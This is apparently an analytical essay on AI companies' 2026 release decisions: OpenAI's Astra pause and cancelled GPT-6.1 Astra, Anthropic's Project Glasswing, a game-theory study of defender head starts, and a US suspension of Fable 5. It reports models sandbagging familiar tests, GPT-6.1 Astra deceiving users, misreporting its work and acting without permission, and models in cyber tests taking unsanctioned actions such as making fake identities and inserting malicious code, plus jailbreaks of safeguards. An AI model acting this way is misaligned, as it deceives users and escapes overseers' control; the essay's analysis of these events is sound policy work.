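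Predictable tests cause a similar delay. A test helps to detect a crossing only if it is sensitive above the threshold, so a company can have excellent tests for the abilities it already understands and still be in the bottom row of the table. A system may also recognize a familiar test and deliberately do badly, which makes the test less sensitive. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should assume the worst plausible result if they find a system doing this and can't overcome it. Bova and colleagues recommend spending part of the testing budget on tests for dangers well beyond the current estimate and the rest on tests close to it. They also warn that competition can deprive testers of resources or stop decision-makers from acting on sound results.

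A single scale of danger is a big simplification, since a system can be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. The model also leaves out false alarms, and the sensitivity of real tests is hard to measure. But the model still shows why a company that waits for a test to demonstrate danger will usually act late. The company can act earlier if it strengthens safeguards when it can't rule danger out, though this will sometimes delay a harmless system.

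Companies are finding it harder to rule out danger. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this judgment was more subjective than it would like and published an extra report on sabotage risk to compensate. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

### Astra in August and September

OpenAI applied the more cautious rule to Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), several days of internal tests showed large advances in cybersecurity and in writing software without supervision. After also hearing from experts, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that Astra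 might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

OpenAI paused the internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor the model's written reasoning in all its agentic uses, including training and evaluation. It also promised to let government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model. It did not halt development completely. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt had not started, because it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, or that the duty ended once the company had specified the new safeguards. Both arguments depend on when the company makes a formal finding, which OpenAI also controls.

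By August 18 the delay had become more disruptive. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of the training that prepares models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Many research projects involving Astra remained on hold until they met the new standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the extra monitoring used about 20% more computing power. OpenAI had expected to finish updating its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework when one was close to that level.

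In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI said further tests had convinced it that the model was Critical. It released Astra two days later, reserving the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to repair their own systems. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake ordinary work for misuse and interrupt it.

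Anthropic made its own models less restrictive at about the same time that OpenAI was adding obstacles for customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes updated versions of Fable and Mythos that would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer cybersecurity tasks per session. Customers had complained about refusals. Fewer interruptions don't necessarily make a model more dangerous, because better filters can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through.

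OpenAI kept adding controls after the release. In November, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the company now trained frontier models without an internet connection. It said the work stopped automatically if monitors detected that a model had gone online, and that staff could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. These measures address the kind of failure that hurt Hugging Face.

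### Anthropic's case against a pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic published a 186-page document on August 14, four days before OpenAI described its pause in detail. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the document, because they prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause.

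The argument is reasonable in principle. A pause is useful only for what a company does with the time, so a company whose safeguards already work gains little from one. OpenAI's pause also doesn't show that Anthropic should have paused, since the two companies had different models and controls.

That summer, Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's case against a pause depended on its control over the conditions in which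 its models ran, and these incidents show that it had not always had that control. They don't prove that its safeguards for customers failed, because tests often run with weaker safeguards than a finished product has.

Anthropic's policy leaves such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company lost no development time by going ahead, and four days later its main rival announced that it was slowing down.

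### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards.

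According to *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the Journal that GPT‑6.1 Astra had fallen short in alignment tests, which measure whether an AI system does what people intend. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this was risky.

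These findings differ from the ones that delayed GPT-6 Astra in August. The concern then was what the model could do, and OpenAI could respond by limiting who got the ability. A tendency to deceive is harder to contain this way because it can affect any user on any task. OpenAI's framework requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for a High or Critical model, but it sets no score that an alignment test must reach. OpenAI therefore cancelled the release under an internal standard that outsiders can't read. It is encouraging that the company went beyond its published thresholds, but it could also lower this internal standard without anyone noticing.

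The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, which was about to hold its developer conference, where it usually presents new products. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. But the company still had other new models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, had come out the week before. Releasing the model would also have been embarrassing, because earlier in September Dario Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow frontier development, and Altman had agreed.

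### Whether restraint lasts when it is expensive

The events of August and September are better evidence of self-restraint than the policies. OpenAI gave up training time, computing power and a planned product because of its own test results, before any customer had complained. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period.

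The cases also show that a company can have selfish reasons to be careful. The attack on Hugging Face had especially embarrassed OpenAI, so it now expected the next accident to hurt it more. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company reasons to grow quickly but makes a scandal more expensive.

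Those reasons are stronger for some dangers than for others. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about whether it has finished a job, so cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra protected OpenAI's product as well as the public. The cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra mainly threaten people who aren't customers, and OpenAI released that model after less than four weeks, with restrictions. This fits the earlier argument that markets reward reliability more than the safety of outsiders, though two decisions are too few to establish a pattern. Releasing the model with restrictions may also have been the right choice, since defenders could use it too.

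None of these delays set OpenAI back so far that it had to choose between safety and its place among the leaders. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said the pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, and argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. Freedman expects the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks a temporary pause by one company isn't enough and wants governments to step in.

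Companies therefore mostly seem to hold models back only while the commercial harm is tolerable, although they can evidently tolerate more than a simple model of the race would predict. A six-month delay would be a harder test if a rival were selling an equally capable model to the company's customers throughout. Anthropic's current policy does not commit it to waiting in that situation, and OpenAI's would let it consider weaker safeguards if the rival had released its model without comparable ones.

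## Giving defenders access before everyone else

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model can give the model first to people who have to defend against that ability, such as the engineers who maintain an operating system. This is a middle option between selling the model to everyone and holding it back. If the defenders use the time well, the later release does less harm, and the company can earn some revenue from the model while it waits.

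### GPT-2 and the 90-day norm

OpenAI's GPT-2 was an early trial of staged release. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had already built and published their own copy of the largest version.

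The nine months gave researchers time to study the model but left them little they could repair, because readers can't install an update that protects them from convincing fake articles. Software companies, however, can fix a security flaw once they know about it, and security researchers have long given them time to do so. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes the details later, usually after 90 days. If a patch comes sooner, the details usually follow about 45 days later, so that users have time to install it.

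*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) cites a 2008 economic analysis that explains why a disclosure deadline works better than immediate publication or permanent secrecy. The deadline gives the developer time to write a patch and a reason to hurry. But the head start protects users only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the developer patches it before anyone else finds it, and users install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it.

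AI weakens all three conditions. Anyone with a good enough AI model can search for the same flaw, and attackers who once needed days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack may now need only hours. Landolt and colleagues therefore look for the defenders' head start in the AI model itself, with defenders getting the new model while attackers still have only the old one.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

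Anthropic tried giving defenders access first with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic believed the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

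Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Many partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to sell equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

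Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported the first results. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic had previously released.

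Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and repairs there went much more slowly. It had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90 days had not yet passed and that its count probably missed some patches. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

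On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants. A week later, on June 9, ordinary customers got Claude Fable 5, the restricted version of Mythos 5. That date follows from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts 177 days from the model's release to December 3. Anthropic could therefore start selling the new model's general abilities nine weeks after launching Glasswing while keeping the dangerous ones for approved users.

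In October Anthropic made the project more permanent. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged it with its Cyber Verification Program, which already gave security professionals models with fewer blocks. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access. This is a trusted-access program, under which approved users keep abilities that the general public may never get. A pre-release window, by contrast, is meant to end, usually when the company thinks defenders have had enough time. OpenAI's Daybreak serves a similar purpose to Anthropic's program, and OpenAI also kept Astra's strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers.

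### The game in *The Oracle's Gambit*

How long should the window be? Landolt and colleagues study this as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The game has 48 rounds, and each round stands for a week. The lab moves first and chooses one of three policies:

- Public release: both sides get the new AI model immediately, so the window W is 0.
- Pre-release: the defender gets it immediately and the attacker gets it after W rounds.
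- Embargo: neither side gets it, and both use the previous AI model for all 48 rounds.

The defender and attacker then compete over one to three flaws that neither has found. In each round, each player can try one step on one flaw. The chance of success depends on the step and on which AI model the player has.

The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping always succeeds and takes one round. Another 11% of users then install the patch each week, so it takes about nine weeks to protect everyone. Landolt and colleagues based this rate on data showing that the software industry takes 63 days on average to fix a flaw.

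The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can instead compare the patched software with the old version and write an exploit from the difference. An attacker with an exploit can use it in every remaining round. Each attack does 1 unit of damage if nobody has the patch, half a unit if half the users have it, and none if they all do.

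Defender welfare is the total damage, counted as a negative number, minus a small cost for everything the defender does. The lab's payoff is

U = defender welfare − c × ℓ,

where c is the cost to the lab of delaying by one round and ℓ is the number of rounds for which it withholds the new AI model from the attacker. That number is 0 for a public release, W for a pre-release and 48 for an embargo. A lab that chooses a longer window gives the defender more protection but pays more for the delay.

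If a step has a 31% chance of success in each round, it takes 1/0.31 = 3.2 rounds on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of writing an exploit, so it needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 rounds. A defender with the same AI model needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 rounds to find the flaw, write the patch, test it and ship it. The same calculation for the other AI models in the study gives these waits:

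| AI model that both sides use | Rounds until the attacker has an exploit | Rounds until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues explain the attacker's advantage by the defender's extra steps. But with the two oldest AI models, the defender still finished first on average. The attacker began finishing first as AI got better at writing exploits. The biggest jump was from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which raised the attacker's chance of writing an exploit in a given round from 14% to 26%.

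If both sides always get the newest AI model at the same time, the game gets faster but not much safer. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, defender welfare improves only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attack frequency (roughly the share of rounds with an attack) rises from 0.27 to 0.34.

A pre-release gives the defender Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6. The defender then needs 10.2 rounds on average and the attacker 11.7, so the defender now ships first. An embargo doesn't achieve this, because it leaves both sides with Opus 4.6 and the defender needs 13.2 rounds.

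The head start is small, though. By the time the attacker has an exploit, 1.5 rounds after the patch ships, only about a sixth of users have installed the patch. This helps explain why the best window reduces attacks but doesn't come close to ending them. With two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 per round, the best window is 24 rounds. It lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, about its level when both sides had GPT-4o, and raises defender welfare by 3.48.

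With one flaw, the best window is 12 rounds. Both windows are a little longer than the defender's average time to ship patches for all the flaws, about 10 rounds for one flaw and 20 for two. Real companies have thousands of flaws and many people working on them at once, so we can't conclude from the game that a real window should last 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues likewise treat the result as support for a pre-release rather than a precise guide to its length.

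### Where the numbers come from

Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the chances of success using test results and system cards for each AI model. The test results show how often an AI model completes a whole task, so estimating the chances for a single step in a single week required guesswork.

The researchers then checked how much the panel's disagreements mattered. For each pair of successive AI models, they drew 150 sets of probabilities from the panel's range and solved the one-flaw game again. A pre-release was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the pair, and the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was at 95%. This suggests that small errors in the probabilities would rarely change the best policy. But one language model played all five roles on the panel, so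 they probably share many of its mistakes, and the true uncertainty is likely to be larger than their disagreement.

Landolt and colleagues had no measured value for how much the lab loses from each round of delay, so they tried many values and chose 0.05 from the range in which the lab faces a real trade-off. At that value, the lab loses 1.2 over 24 rounds, much less than the 3.48 that the defender gains. If the lab lost more than about 0.145 per round, a 24-round window would be worse for it than immediate release, although a shorter window might still be worthwhile.

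The lab in this game also counts every unit of damage to the defender as its own loss, which real companies don't. A company that counted only a third of that damage would gain about 1.16 from the 24-round window, slightly less than it would lose from the delay. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab may choose a shorter window than society would want. The game doesn't include the option of selling a version with the dangerous abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This option reduces the losses from delay, so it should make companies more willing to wait.

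### Whether attackers stay behind

In the game, the lab decides exactly when the attacker gets the new ability. In reality, the attacker can get a similar ability from another developer, perhaps one that publishes its weights. Twenty-four weeks from April 7 would have ended on September 22, but in August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, judged that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found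 GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity.

Attackers could therefore have had something comparable 17 to 21 weeks after Glasswing began. That head start is shorter than the best window for two flaws but longer than the best window for one, so the early access was probably still useful. Anthropic limited unrestricted use of its own models to approved organizations for more than 24 weeks, but after August this no longer kept the ability away from attackers.

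Estimates of the usual gap between open and closed models vary. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with the best closed models. The gap it reports, 26 to 30 weeks, is slightly longer than the window in the game. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). That was down from six to ten months through most of 2025, so pre-release windows may have to become shorter.

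Raschka's figures for general ability are lower. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that the best public closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap when the weights came out is more relevant to the length of a window, because attackers can use the model from then on. For Kimi, that gap was 64 days.

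On average, a nine-week window would end before the defender in the game had shipped its first patch. But general ability isn't the same as hacking skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. People who download the weights might be able to restore some of that ability with further training. Raschka also compares only public models, and a company gains some extra time if it starts a pre-release while its model is still private.

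Competitors with closed models can also end a window early by releasing an equally capable model without restrictions. OpenAI released Astra 21 weeks after Glasswing began. If OpenAI had sold Astra's full cyber abilities to everyone, Anthropic could not have kept attackers behind by restricting Mythos. Attackers could also steal access through a single careless user at any participating organization, and about 200 organizations had joined or been invited to join Glasswing by June.

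Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was already too late to keep these cyber abilities from malicious people. That seems right in the long term, but it was too early to use it as an argument against giving defenders a head start. The US center, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, then a leading open-weight model, had cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the defender still benefits from getting Mythos Preview first when the attacker already has Opus 4.6.

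### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A head start is useful only if defenders finish their repairs. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review of the ledger that the security company published on November 9, counts 37,966 findings, of which 217 are marked as fixed. In two months Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had told maintainers about another 4,866 flaws, which were still unfixed according to the ledger.

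These numbers understate how many flaws were repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked them against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, including many whose status in the ledger hadn't changed. The ledger also leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software. Even so, 629 is only about 12% of the 5,087 findings that the dashboard lists as reported to maintainers. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws and that VulnCheck advertises its products at the end of the review. KIberblick itself runs a small flaw-finding service.

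Much of the delay comes from checking that a finding is real, new and serious before anyone spends time on a patch, a step the game leaves out. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. In the game, a defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch only 1.5 rounds before an attacker with Opus 4.6 has an exploit. If checking added more than 11 days on average, the attacker would be ahead again.

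Poor reports slow maintainers down further. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer tool used by many programs, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public by early November, he had rejected 19 for describing no security flaw, confirmed six as real but minor, and not yet assessed nine. Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave ratings that severe to only 51.3%.

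Careful checking can help. KIberblick's service verifies each finding and sends the maintainers proof, and they have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But checking each report takes time, and such a small service avoids the problem partly by finding fewer flaws.

Unfixed findings also become more dangerous over time, because other people can find the same flaws. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Some may be repeated findings by Anthropic. Others suggest that separate researchers are finding the same flaws, which an attacker with a similar AI model could also find. VulnCheck reports that attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it attributes to Anthropic, and considers this a reason to doubt the danger. This is weak evidence either way, because attackers would also have used few of the flaws if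 the head start had worked and defenders had fixed most of them first.

Patches can even help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. The model used published fixes to build working attacks against six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. Once a user loaded a malicious web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords.

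In the game, attackers can't study a patch until it ships, and by the next round some users already have it. The Firefox experiment shows that attackers may be able to start earlier. An AI company can't solve this by extending its own early-access window, because GLM-5.3 is already public. Mozilla would have to deliver updates faster or keep the code of its fixes private for longer.

More money for repairs might protect people better than another month of restricted access. When Landolt and colleagues varied the chances of success, the defender's ability to write and test patches had the largest effect on welfare and on whether attacks succeeded. Anthropic's free credits pay for an AI model that can help with both, but volunteers still have to decide whether to accept the results. Donations total $4 million, compared with $100 million in credits.

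Defenders also don't always need the newest model. In three weeks, companies patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. They were fixing their own code and could assign employees to it. They would have made those fixes even if Anthropic had given nobody early access to Mythos Preview.

### Who benefits from being chosen

Glasswing's launch partners were large American organizations, and several, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. These vendors could improve their products and fix their own software before most competitors got the same tool. Smaller competitors had to wait, and their customers would be more exposed if a model like GLM-5.3 arrived before those companies had fixed their software.

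Starting with large companies makes sense because a single fix to a popular operating system can protect billions of people, but it also gives an advantage to companies that are already powerful. The game doesn't capture this advantage because it has only one defender. Letting more organizations apply, as Anthropic did in October, makes access fairer but gives Anthropic more users to check. Governments have also begun to help choose who gets early access.

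The benefits also depend on how many people a defender can afford to employ. By May, Palo Alto Networks had released more than five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. SecurityPal (2026), another security company, contrasts this with the 75 serious open-source flaws that volunteers had patched by then. Large companies use open-source software too, so they have some reason to help those volunteers. Several Glasswing partners searched open-source code as part of the project.

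Early access also brings Anthropic publicity and customers. The company announced the strongest model available, said it was too dangerous for the public, and planned to charge partners for it later. Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's review, wondered whether the project was an "overhyped marketing campaign" because its first announcement gave so little evidence. Altman had made much the same complaint about Anthropic's presentation in April.

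Outsiders have since confirmed Mythos Preview's abilities. Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox flaws itself, and the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. But nobody has measured how many attacks the early access prevented, and a company would need to show that benefit to justify a long restriction. The project can still be useful even though it benefits the company commercially. The commercial benefits may even have made it possible, since a company that earns money and goodwill during the early-access period has less reason to cut it short.

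### Why the method suits software flaws

A head start for defenders is unusually valuable in software because they look for the same flaws as attackers, so an AI model that is good at attacking is also good at showing what to fix. A patch can also be copied at almost no cost, and once users install it, the flaw is gone. But some machines remain vulnerable for years because their owners never update them, and a pre-release window does little for those owners.

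Biology lacks most of these features. If an AI model helped someone design a dangerous virus, defenders with the same model would have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it. If they completed the first two steps in *The Oracle's Gambit* as quickly as a defender with Mythos Preview, but testing took a year on average instead of under three weeks, they would need about 59 weeks before they could start delivering anything. That is longer than the whole game. An attacker with the older AI model would need about 12 weeks.

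These numbers are only an illustration, since making a virus is very different from writing an exploit. But a head start of a few months would probably end with most of the defensive work unfinished. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous biology tasks it received. Early access could still help with narrower jobs, such as improving the checks that companies make before they sell custom DNA. For the most dangerous abilities in biology, though, a lasting restriction makes more sense than a head start, and companies can maintain one only if they don't publish the model's weights.

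A head start is even less suited to preventing loss of control, because the danger comes from the AI system itself. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a head start works by giving the defender a better AI model than the attacker has. If the new model is the attacker, giving it to defenders first puts it inside the organizations that need protection. Outside experts can use early access to look for signs of deception or sabotage, but they are then testing whether the model is safe to use at all. They usually can't fix a serious problem themselves and have to rely on the company to retrain or contain the model.

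## Government review before release

Anthropic itself decided who would get Mythos Preview first and how long everyone else would wait. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in such decisions. That month it announced a voluntary review of models with strong cyber abilities, issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another.

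### The order of June 2

President Trump created the review with an executive order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives federal agencies 60 days to prepare a test and a procedure.

The test is classified and measures how good a model is at cyber tasks. A model that scores above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Only cyber abilities count, so a model would not qualify just for being able to help design a biological virus or for deceiving its users.

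The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who are supposed to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

Two other parts of the order address problems that Glasswing ran into. Agencies must help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. They must also set up a clearinghouse with the industry to check reported software flaws and distribute patches, work that had overwhelmed volunteer maintainers.

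The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they can have it before everyone else. A company could therefore follow the procedure exactly and still release its model to the public months later.

The order also bars reading these provisions as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what agencies can do under this part of the order. A later clause leaves their powers under other laws untouched, so the order does not guarantee that the government will never block a release. Another clause prevents companies from using the order to sue the government.

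An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, while some people in the industry wanted 14. According to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for testing most serious risks. Fourteen days include only 10 working days. The final version's 30 days include about 21, which is just enough to meet the European standard if the government has the model for the whole period.

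EY notes that on May 5 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already announced voluntary agreements with several developers to examine models before release. The order went further by bringing in the intelligence agencies and giving the government a say in who gets a model first.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The company said it had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, with help from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

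Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower technique, a prompt that led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to officials.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

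The department used export control law, which governs what companies can send abroad. It sent an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a license for a particular export. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately and avoids the public consultation that a new rule would require.

The legal basis was doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that one rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It was also unclear whether using Fable counts as an export. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable users see only the model's answers, not its weights, and the department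 had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is that a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules already exempt the version of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

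The evidence was also weak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had described the jailbreak only verbally and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. After more testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit.

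Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic and the executives were right, the suspension barely hindered attackers, who could get the same results from models still on sale.

In the government's defense, Fable shared Mythos 5's abilities, and officials learned of a way around its safeguards three days after its release. They could not know immediately whether worse would follow, which could justify suspending the model for a few days while testers compared it with others. An 18-day suspension is harder to justify, since Anthropic had made a first comparison by the evening of June 12.

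The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

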